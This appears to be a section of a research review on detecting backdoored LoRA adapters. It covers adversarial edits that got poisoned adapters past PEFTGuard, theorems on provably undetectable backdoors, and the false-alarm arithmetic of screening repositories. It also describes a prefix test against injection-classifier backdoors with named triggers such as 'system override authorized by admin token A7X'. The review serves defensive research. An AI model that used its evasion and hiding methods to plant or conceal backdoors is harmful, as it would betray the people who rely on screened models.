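The poisoned adapters in the detector tests so far came from ordinary training on poisoned data, and nobody tried to make them look clean. An adaptive attacker, who knows how the detector works, would try to disguise them. The attacker's options depend mainly on who trains the model.

### What each attacker controls

An attacker who only contributes data does not run the training, so they cannot aim for particular final weights. The victim runs the training and knows every setting, so they can train closely matched clean reference models if they have some data they trust.

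Someone who trains and publishes an adapter can change the training itself, edit the finished weights, and check the result against any detector whose code is public. The published tests of PEFTGuard, the spectral detector and Z-PEFT cover only part of this:

| What the attacker does | Tests of these three detectors |
|---|---|
| Adds poisoned examples that someone else trains on | all three, since the adapters come from ordinary training on poisoned data |
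| Trains on poisoned data in the ordinary way and publishes the result | the same tests |
| Edits a finished adapter to fool the detector | PEFTGuard only |
| Trains the adapter with the detector in mind | none |

The high accuracies in earlier sections therefore say most about a data contributor, or about a publisher who is careless or doesn't expect inspection.

### Editing a finished adapter

Sun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard on edited versions of backdoored film-review adapters for Llama-2-7B. They first added random noise, and the detector still caught every adapter, even at a noise level that reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary reviews from 97% to 65%. Random changes to a billion numbers probably cancel out in the sums the detector calculates.

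They then used four standard methods for fooling a classifier, called FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD and C&W, which calculate small changes to an input that push the classifier towards the wrong answer. Here the input is the adapter. Sun and colleagues assumed a strong attacker, who can train a copy of PEFTGuard on the same data and prepare the edits against the copy. The table gives the results at the setting where each method evaded the detector most often:

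| Method | Adapters that evaded PEFTGuard | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| FGSM | 92% | 44.9% | 13.9% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 96.9% | 45.5% |
| PGD | 100% | 83.4% | 40.8% |
| C&W | 86.8% | 97.0% | 57.0% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that evasion comes at "a considerable cost to the adversary". FGSM supports this conclusion because it ruined the adapter, but the other attacks support it less. At milder settings, I-FGSM and PGD each got 65% of the adapters past the detector, while accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 97.1% and the backdoor still worked on about 79% of triggered reviews. In another test, 34% of the adapters evaded detection and the backdoor still worked 94% of the time.

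The averages also hide large differences between adapters. For I-FGSM in the table, the backdoor's average success is 45.5%, with a spread of 48 percentage points. If that spread is a standard deviation across adapters, as seems likely, it is close to the largest possible for values between 0% and 100%. The backdoor must then have almost disappeared in some adapters and survived almost intact in others, and a publisher needs only one adapter where it works.

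These tests don't represent an attacker who controls training. Each edit starts from one finished adapter and stays close to it, whereas training can produce completely different weights with the same behaviour. Someone who controls training can also make the same edits afterwards, so the evasion rates are better read as a minimum for what a skilled publisher could achieve against this version of PEFTGuard. But the tests kept the detector fixed, and a defender could retrain it on edited adapters or add a second detector that the attacker has not seen. A detector that uses singular values, for example, might flag edits that evade PEFTGuard.

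### Does hiding weaken the backdoor?

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker does not adapt to their detector, and they call robustness against adaptive attackers an open problem. They expect that making the update look more ordinary would also make the backdoor less effective. Pitzalis and colleagues likewise did not test Z-PEFT against an attacker who imitates the statistics of clean adapters, and neither group measured the expected trade-off.

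There is some reason to think the signal survives an attacker who expects inspection. In Luong and Chen's linear classifier, an update that is too weak along the trigger direction cannot override the base model's normal answer. PEFTGuard's results also suggest a trade-off, since the backdoor usually worked less well at settings where more adapters evaded detection. But that loss was a side effect of the particular edits tested, and a better attacker might evade detection while damaging the backdoor less.

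The main difficulty is that the statistic a detector computes from the weight update may have little to do with how well the backdoor works. Lelle's working backdoors on Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed the spread of norms, although nobody had tried to hide them, so an attacker would not have had to weaken them to evade a detector using that statistic. On the 1.5B model, a few poisoned examples raised the same statistic without producing a working backdoor. If there is a trade-off between hiding a backdoor and keeping it effective, its size probably depends on the statistic and the base model.

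Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attackers can make backdoors harder to find in a model's weights. To measure how well the signal survives such an attacker, researchers would have to train adapters to evade a detector, record how much of the backdoor remains at each detection rate, and then let the defender retrain the detector.

### Backdoors that provably escape inspection

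Experiments can only show that a particular attacker beat a particular detector. Cryptographers have asked whether any detector could work against every attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no program that runs in a feasible time can tell the company's model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than chance.

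This requirement is very strong because it covers every statistic that an inspector could feasibly compute, including norms, entropies and the scores of trained classifiers. Each would have an AUROC of practically 0.5.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results. The first applies to any classifier, but only when the inspector is limited to sending inputs and looking at outputs. It assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The proof relies on digital signatures, and the mechanism is not hidden from someone who reads the weights. Such a reader might notice something odd in the model, but still could not find an input that sets it off. This result supports inspecting weights, since it shows that testing behaviour can never be enough.

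In the second result, the inspector sees all the weights and the training data and still cannot detect the backdoor. This result covers a much narrower class of models: networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed while the output layer is trained. The attacker trains honestly on the correct data and tampers only with the source of the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are infeasible to solve. A variant for another type of hidden unit assumes that it is infeasible to find certain faint patterns in noisy data. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept because training normally changes the random starting weights in real networks, and it is unknown whether the backdoor would survive that.

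Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extend undetectable backdoors to deep networks whose weights the inspector can read. Their result requires honest developers to obfuscate their models before release too, rewriting them so that they behave the same but nobody can understand how they work. They assume one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can feasibly tell apart the scrambled versions of two equal-sized programs that always give the same outputs. For language models, they also need a way to hide information inside ordinary-looking text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

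A more recent result holds even if the inspector has unlimited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) considers deep networks whose first layer compresses the input with fixed random weights. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Under these conditions, the backdoored and honest models have almost the same probability distribution. If the statistical distance between the two distributions is 0.01, no score can have an AUROC above 0.51. The distance shrinks roughly with the square root of m/n when the first layer reduces n numbers to m, so stronger compression hides the backdoor better.

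Unlike the others, this backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a distant one to which the model gives almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that someone without the key to the lattice-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues can efficiently find adversarial inputs that work even better than the backdoor's own. An undetectable backdoor therefore doesn't necessarily give its owner an ability that others lack.

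| Result | Models covered | What the inspector has | Assumed to be infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first | any classifier | inputs and outputs | reversing one-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second | one hidden layer of fixed random weights | weights and training data | lattice problems, or finding faint patterns in noise |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | networks obfuscated before release | weights | reversing one-way functions and breaking the obfuscation |
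| Bogdanov and colleagues | deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions | weights and unlimited computing power | nothing for hiding the backdoor; lattice problems for keeping others from using it |

### Why ordinary poisoning is a different case

If the theorems' assumptions hold, no feasible inspection can guarantee that an arbitrary neural network is free of backdoors. The theorems do not rule out a narrower guarantee, for example for LoRA adapters from a specified training procedure, but nobody seems to have proved one.

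The proofs also don't show that ordinary data poisoning is undetectable. In each proof that lets the inspector read the weights, the attacker does something other than poison the data, such as tampering with the random numbers or planting the backdoor before the model is obfuscated. A poisoner who trains in the usual way doesn't have that control over the weights, and the detectors in earlier sections often did detect the poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues write that data-poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable". They base this on defences that look for unusual patterns in how a model represents its training examples, so it isn't direct evidence about weight updates.

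Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a mathematical reason to separate the two cases. Suppose a secret rule decides which inputs are triggers, and the model can learn the rule only from the labels of the poisoned examples. If the model does learn it, a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn from examples.

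Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy case, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models separated new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In the hard case, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy on new lists, although the attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples.

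Kaneko's theorem is about working out the trigger rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. It also assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which someone who has just downloaded an adapter doesn't have. In another experiment, Kaneko obtained examples by running a trigger-search method on the backdoored model, using triggers that fired only when every string in them was present. This worked well for one or two strings, needed more examples for three to eight, and failed in most runs with ten. The theorem therefore removes one possible obstacle for the defender, but it does not imply that the poisoned update will look unusual, and it does not cover a publisher who writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

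### Checking the training or removing the backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client could verify the training instead of the finished model, by having the company prove that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. Their second backdoor can be planted by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, so the client would also have to supply those numbers or check where they came from. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and the client has to know in advance what procedure to ask for. The check would not catch poisoned data, because a company that ran the agreed procedure on a poisoned training set would still pass.

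Another option is to treat every adapter as if it might contain a backdoor. Sun and colleagues tried this on a film-review adapter whose backdoor always worked. Further training on 2,500 clean reviews per class cut the backdoor's success rate to 9.8%. Also blending the weights with those of the original model cut it to 7.2%, compared with 4.6% without any attack, and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by less than one percentage point. But that backdoor came from ordinary poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for any network there is another of similar size that behaves identically but does not change under further gradient training, so a publisher who expects retraining could in principle make retraining useless.

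## What do the reported accuracies mean for screening real models?

A repository can only use a detector that rarely flags clean adapters, even if attackers make no effort to hide. The published tests include few clean adapters and about as many poisoned ones, so they give at best a rough idea of how often a detector flags clean adapters.

### What zero false alarms can hide

The spectral detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues flagged none of the 50 clean test adapters in each model family. Its true false-positive rate could still be well above zero. If that rate is p, the chance that n clean adapters all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

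p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 50, this is 5.8%. A detector that wrongly flags one clean adapter in 17 would still flag none in a sample of 50 about one time in 20.

| Clean adapters tested, none flagged | The true false-positive rate could be up to |
|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Pooling the three model families gives 150 clean adapters and a limit of 2.0%, but that limit applies only to the average of the three detectors. PEFTGuard's perfect scores also come from 50 clean adapters per setting. Sun and colleagues averaged the results of three training runs, which shows that the training is stable but adds no clean adapters if the test set stayed the same. The formula applies to missed attacks too, so a detector that caught all 50 poisoned adapters might still miss up to 5.8% of such adapters.

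The row for four adapters applies to Lelle's experiments on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Lelle set each threshold at the highest of four clean scores, so none of those four adapters could trigger a false alarm. The formula still holds, because the threshold flags more than a share p of all clean adapters only if none of the four scored in the top p.

These limits also assume that the adapters an inspector will see have tasks and training settings like those in the test.

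### When poisoned adapters are rare

Half of the adapters in the spectral detector's test are poisoned. With that mix, if a detector catches every poisoned adapter and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones, about 98% of the adapters it flags are poisoned. A repository would probably have a very different mix.

Lelle puts the number of LoRA adapters on public repositories in the hundreds of thousands. Suppose a repository has 100,000, of which 100 are poisoned, and uses the same detector. It catches all 100, but it also flags 2% of the 99,900 clean adapters, which is 1,998. Of the 2,098 flagged adapters, fewer than 5% are poisoned. In general, if a share π of all adapters is poisoned, and the detector flags a share d of the poisoned ones and a share f of the clean ones, then the share of flags that are right is

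πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 5,794 | 1.7% |
| 2% | 1,998 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 91% |

For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the share of poisoned adapters, here 0.1%. Showing that a detector achieves this would require running it on nearly 3,000 clean adapters without a false alarm.

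A flag that is right 5% of the time can still be useful. A flagged adapter has about a 1 in 21 chance of being poisoned, compared with 1 in 1,000 for adapters overall, and screening reduces the number that need a closer look from 100,000 to about 2,100. But a repository that deleted every flagged adapter would mostly delete the work of honest publishers.

### Who sets the threshold?

Pitzalis and colleagues tested Z-PEFT by counting the poisoned adapters in each test set and flagging that many of the highest-scoring adapters, so they didn't have to choose a threshold. If a test has 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters, they flag the top 50, and for each poisoned adapter outside the top 50, a clean one is flagged instead. Misses and false alarms are therefore equal in number, and an accuracy of 90% would mean five of each.

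Nobody knows how many adapters in a real repository are poisoned. If the operators of the repository above guessed 1%, they would flag 1,000 adapters, and at least 900 of those would be clean. Pitzalis and colleagues say that their accuracies measure how well the scores separate the two groups, not the accuracy an inspector would get in use. That applies to the 89% to 97% they report for news attacks that were missing from the training set.

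Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fixed the spectral detector's threshold before the test, using a random fifth of their calibration adapters, or about 80 clean and 20 poisoned ones. Clean and poisoned scores did not overlap in any model family, so the researchers set the threshold in the gap, at 0.38 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their rule for overlapping scores, which maximises the share of poisoned adapters caught minus the share of clean ones flagged, would work poorly for a repository. Suppose one threshold catches 99% of poisoned adapters and flags 5% of clean ones, while a stricter one catches 90% and flags 0.1%. The differences are 94 and 89.9 percentage points, so the rule selects the first. Among the 100,000 adapters, the first threshold would catch 99 poisoned adapters and raise 4,995 false alarms, while the stricter one would catch 90 and raise 100.

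### What else differs between the two groups?

A detector may also score well without detecting the poison. If the clean adapters were trained on one task and the poisoned adapters on another, a classifier could tell them apart by task.

PADBench mostly avoids this. For each setting, Sun and colleagues drew the clean and backdoored training sets at random from the same task data, then poisoned 5% of the examples in the backdoored sets. The two groups can still differ in ways unrelated to the trigger. Every poisoned film review is labelled "positive". If the reviews started out evenly split and the attack relabelled only negative ones, the share of positive labels would rise from 50% to 55%. Similarly, the share of news items labelled "World" would rise from 25% to 30%. The biblical and grammatical triggers also require software to rewrite the text, so a classifier might learn to recognise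 adapters trained on machine-written paraphrases. Clean adapters trained on the same paraphrases with correct labels would be a good control.

The spectral benchmark is harder to judge. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues call it "matched", which seems to mean only that all three model families have the same numbers and kinds of adapters. The clean adapters come from eight named datasets, while the poisoned ones are described only by trigger and poison rate. The results do rule out the possibility that all the poisoned adapters came from one of those eight datasets and the classifier only recognised that dataset. It would then have also given high scores to the roughly ten clean adapters from that dataset in the validation set, but the clean and poisoned scores didn't overlap. If the poisoned adapters came from a ninth dataset, or from a training script with other settings, that difference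 alone could explain the perfect scores.

Lelle's clean and poisoned adapters are the most closely matched, since they share the same 546 ordinary examples. Lelle added the poisoned examples to these instead of replacing any, to keep the model's exposure to clean data constant. Exposure still fell slightly, because the number of training steps was fixed, so 25 extra examples cut the passes through the data from 5.9 to 5.6. That drop is small, but the change in the norms was also small.

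The studies also differ on what counts as poisoned. PADBench includes adapters whose backdoors rarely work, and Sun and colleagues want the detector to catch them. Lelle trained an adapter with five poisoned examples, too few for the trigger to work, and counts it as a success that the behavioural test described below classifies the adapter as clean. By Sun and colleagues' standard, that would be a miss. An inspector needs their standard to detect tampering with the data, and Lelle's to detect dangerous adapters.

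A sound test would pair each poisoned adapter with a clean one and keep the following the same within the pair:

| Keep the same | Otherwise a classifier may learn to recognise |
|---|---|
| Base model, adapter method, rank, α and modified matrices | the adapter's configuration |
| Task and ordinary examples | the task |
| Number of examples, training steps and learning rate | how long or how hard the model was trained |
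| Share of each label, and length and tone of the answers | the style of the answers |
| Seeds | the starting values |
| A repeated phrase, with correct answers in the clean adapter | repetition |

All of these should vary from pair to pair as much as they do among real adapters. The test should also include both clean and poisoned adapters with tasks and training settings that are absent from the detector's training data.

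### Testing behaviour with a list of prefixes

The main alternative to inspecting the weights is to run the adapter and look for strange behaviour. Lelle built such a test for the adapters that label prompts INJECTION or BENIGN. For each short prefix on a list, the inspector puts the prefix in front of each of the 60 test prompts known to be injections and calculates the fraction that the adapter labels BENIGN.

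Lelle summarizes these rates by their average over all prefixes and by the gap between the highest rate and that average. The gap is large when a single prefix has an unusual effect. With 20 poisoned examples, the most effective prefix made the adapter accept 53% of the injections, while the average was 9%, so the gap was 0.44. With 25, the highest rate was 100%, and the average rose to 30% because many related prefixes had also started to work.

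The full list had 21 prefixes: the real trigger ("per RFC 8472 section 3.2"), five other RFC citations, five citations of other technical standards, five rare phrases and five claims of authority. An inspector wouldn't know the trigger, so Lelle also tried the list without it, and then without any RFC citation. The results are for the same four clean and 30 poisoned adapters as in the weight analysis:

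| Prefixes | AUROC, gap | AUROC, average rate | Poisoned adapters caught with no clean one flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30 of 30 with either number |
| 20, without the trigger | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30 of 30 with either number |
| 15, without any RFC citation | 0.91 | 0.93 | 25 (gap) or 26 (average rate) |

Leaving out the exact trigger made no difference, because the backdoor responds to almost any RFC citation. Without RFC citations, the test missed only adapters with 15 to 19 poisoned examples, in which the backdoor worked about 30% to 55% of the time on average.

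The test did much worse with a second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". The model learned the phrase as a whole and responded only to it and close variants. When the list contained neither the phrase nor its variants, the gaps for three poisoned adapters were 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and the gap for a clean adapter was 0.029. Yet the backdoors worked on 67% to 90% of triggered prompts. The average rate separated poisoned from clean somewhat better, at 0.008 to 0.019 for the poisoned adapters and 0.004 for the clean one. A fixed list will therefore probably give little warning of a backdoor triggered by an unusual phrase.

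The test also checks for only one kind of error, so it would miss a backdoor that made the adapter reject harmless prompts unless the inspector also ran the adapter on harmless prompts. An adapter that writes free text has no single wrong answer to count.

### How far does the behavioural threshold carry over?

Lelle set the gap threshold at 0.025 using the 1.5B model, and it worked unchanged on Qwen 2.5 7B, where the norm statistic had failed. All six poisoned adapters tested there had gaps between 0.38 and 0.85, while the clean one had a gap of 0.016. The threshold also correctly classified three poisoned adapters and one clean one on Llama 3.2 1B. Lelle considers this the strongest result of the study.

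The test on new models is good evidence that working backdoors stand out, provided the list contains something close to the trigger. It provides only weak evidence about false alarms because it includes just one clean adapter for each new model. In the experiment with the second trigger, a clean adapter trained on the original 1.5B model had a gap of 0.031 on the full list, which is above the threshold. Lelle doesn't comment on this false alarm.

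The threshold is so low that one or two of the 60 prompts can decide the result, since each changes a prefix's rate by 0.017. The published figures suggest that the highest-scoring clean adapter in the calibration group accepted two of the 60 injections with its worst prefix, a rate of 0.033, and had an average rate of 0.008. The difference is the threshold, 0.025. The clean adapter at 0.031 seems to have accepted two injections as well, but its average was lower, so its gap was larger. The list had also grown to 45 prefixes, which gives a clean adapter more chances of a high rate on one of them. A higher threshold, perhaps 0.1, would avoid such false alarms, but Lelle found that with the 20-prefix list it would catch only about 80% of the 30 poisoned adapters.

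An inspector could search for triggers instead of using a fixed list. In a trial on three clean and three poisoned adapters, Lelle tried 64 random six-token prefixes and improved them by changing one token at a time. The best prefix for each poisoned adapter had a stronger effect than the best one for any clean adapter. This result is more encouraging than Lelle suggests, although six adapters are very few. Lelle calls this an easy case with "saturated" backdoors, but the poisoned adapters were trained on 15 poisoned examples, and with that many the backdoor worked only 31% of the time on average in the main experiment.

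The same trial included STRIP, an older method that mixes other text into an input and measures how much the model's answers vary. STRIP relies on a trigger keeping a backdoored model's answer fixed, but the poisoned adapters' answers varied more than the clean ones', and the AUROC was 0. This may be because the trigger was only half learned, which would leave a model's answers split between two labels. The trial also gave STRIP inputs that already contained the trigger, which an inspector wouldn't have.

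### Using both checks

Lelle recommends flagging an adapter if either the behavioural test or the norm statistic flags it. On the 1.5B model, when the list had no RFC citations, the norm statistic caught all six poisoned adapters that the behavioural test missed. The six include every adapter missed by at least one of the test's two numbers, the gap and the average rate. The gap missed five and the average rate missed four, so only three were missed by both.

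The norm statistic caught all 30 poisoned adapters by itself, so adding the behavioural test could not catch any more. The combination also makes errors, although Lelle reports a perfect AUROC for it with any list. It uses the gap threshold of 0.025 from the list with RFC citations. Without those citations, the highest gap for a clean adapter was 0.028, so the combined rule would flag at least one of the four clean adapters. On the 7B model, where the norms are nearly useless, the combination relies almost entirely on the behavioural test.

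Flagging an adapter when either check does also adds up the false alarms. Suppose each check catches 90% of poisoned adapters and flags 2% of clean ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. In the repository with 100 poisoned adapters among 100,000, the two rules would give:

| Rule | Poisoned adapters caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if either check does | 99 | 3,956 |
| Flag only if both do | 81 | 40 |

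A repository that wants to remove adapters automatically would need something like the second rule. The two checks' mistakes are probably somewhat related. The gap and the norm statistic ranked the 34 adapters in fairly similar order (rank correlation 0.74), but most of those adapters were poisoned, so this is little evidence of whether both checks would flag the same clean ones.

### Cost and access

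Inspecting the weights is cheap once a detector exists. The times below for the three trained detectors are rough estimates from the totals that Pitzalis and colleagues measured on a machine with 56 logical processor cores:

| Check | What the inspector has to prepare | Work per adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of norms | clean adapters for the same base model, rank and task | under 1 second on one core |
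| Spectral detector, first version | 500 labelled adapters for each model | about 0.1 seconds |
| Z-PEFT | hundreds of labelled adapters, with varied attacks | about 2 seconds |
| PEFTGuard | about 100 or more labelled adapters for each setting | about 10 seconds |
| Prefix test | prompts with known answers and a list of prefixes | 1,200 short answers from the running model |

At one second each, a single core could compute the norm statistic for 100,000 adapters in 28 hours, not counting downloads. The prefix test with 20 prefixes would need 120 million answers, and someone would have to find suitable test prompts for every task. The prefix test is therefore more practical as a second check on flagged adapters, or for a company about to use one particular adapter, since the company knows what the adapter is for and may already have test data.

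Users cannot inspect a model's weights if they can reach it only through an API, which sends their prompts to the provider's computers and returns the answers. Only the provider and any outside auditors it gives access to can examine the weights. Everyone else has to rely on testing the model's behaviour.

### Adapters from real repositories

All the accuracies above come from adapters that researchers trained for their experiments. These tests don't show how many poisoned adapters public repositories contain, so the figure of 100 in 100,000 is an assumption. They also don't show whether any repository already screens its uploads by their weights. Pitzalis and colleagues warn that Z-PEFT may perform differently on backdoors found in practice.

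A trial on real uploads could be informative even without any known poisoned adapters. Researchers could run a detector on 3,000 random adapters from a repository and count the flags. If it flagged 300, either the repository would contain many poisoned adapters or the detector would produce too many false positives to be useful for screening. Checking a few dozen of the 300 by hand would probably show which. If it flagged three, the false-positive rate on that repository would be around 0.1% or lower. The trial wouldn't show how many poisoned adapters the detector had missed. To estimate that, the researchers could add their own poisoned adapters to the sample, trained with the same tasks and settings as the real uploads.
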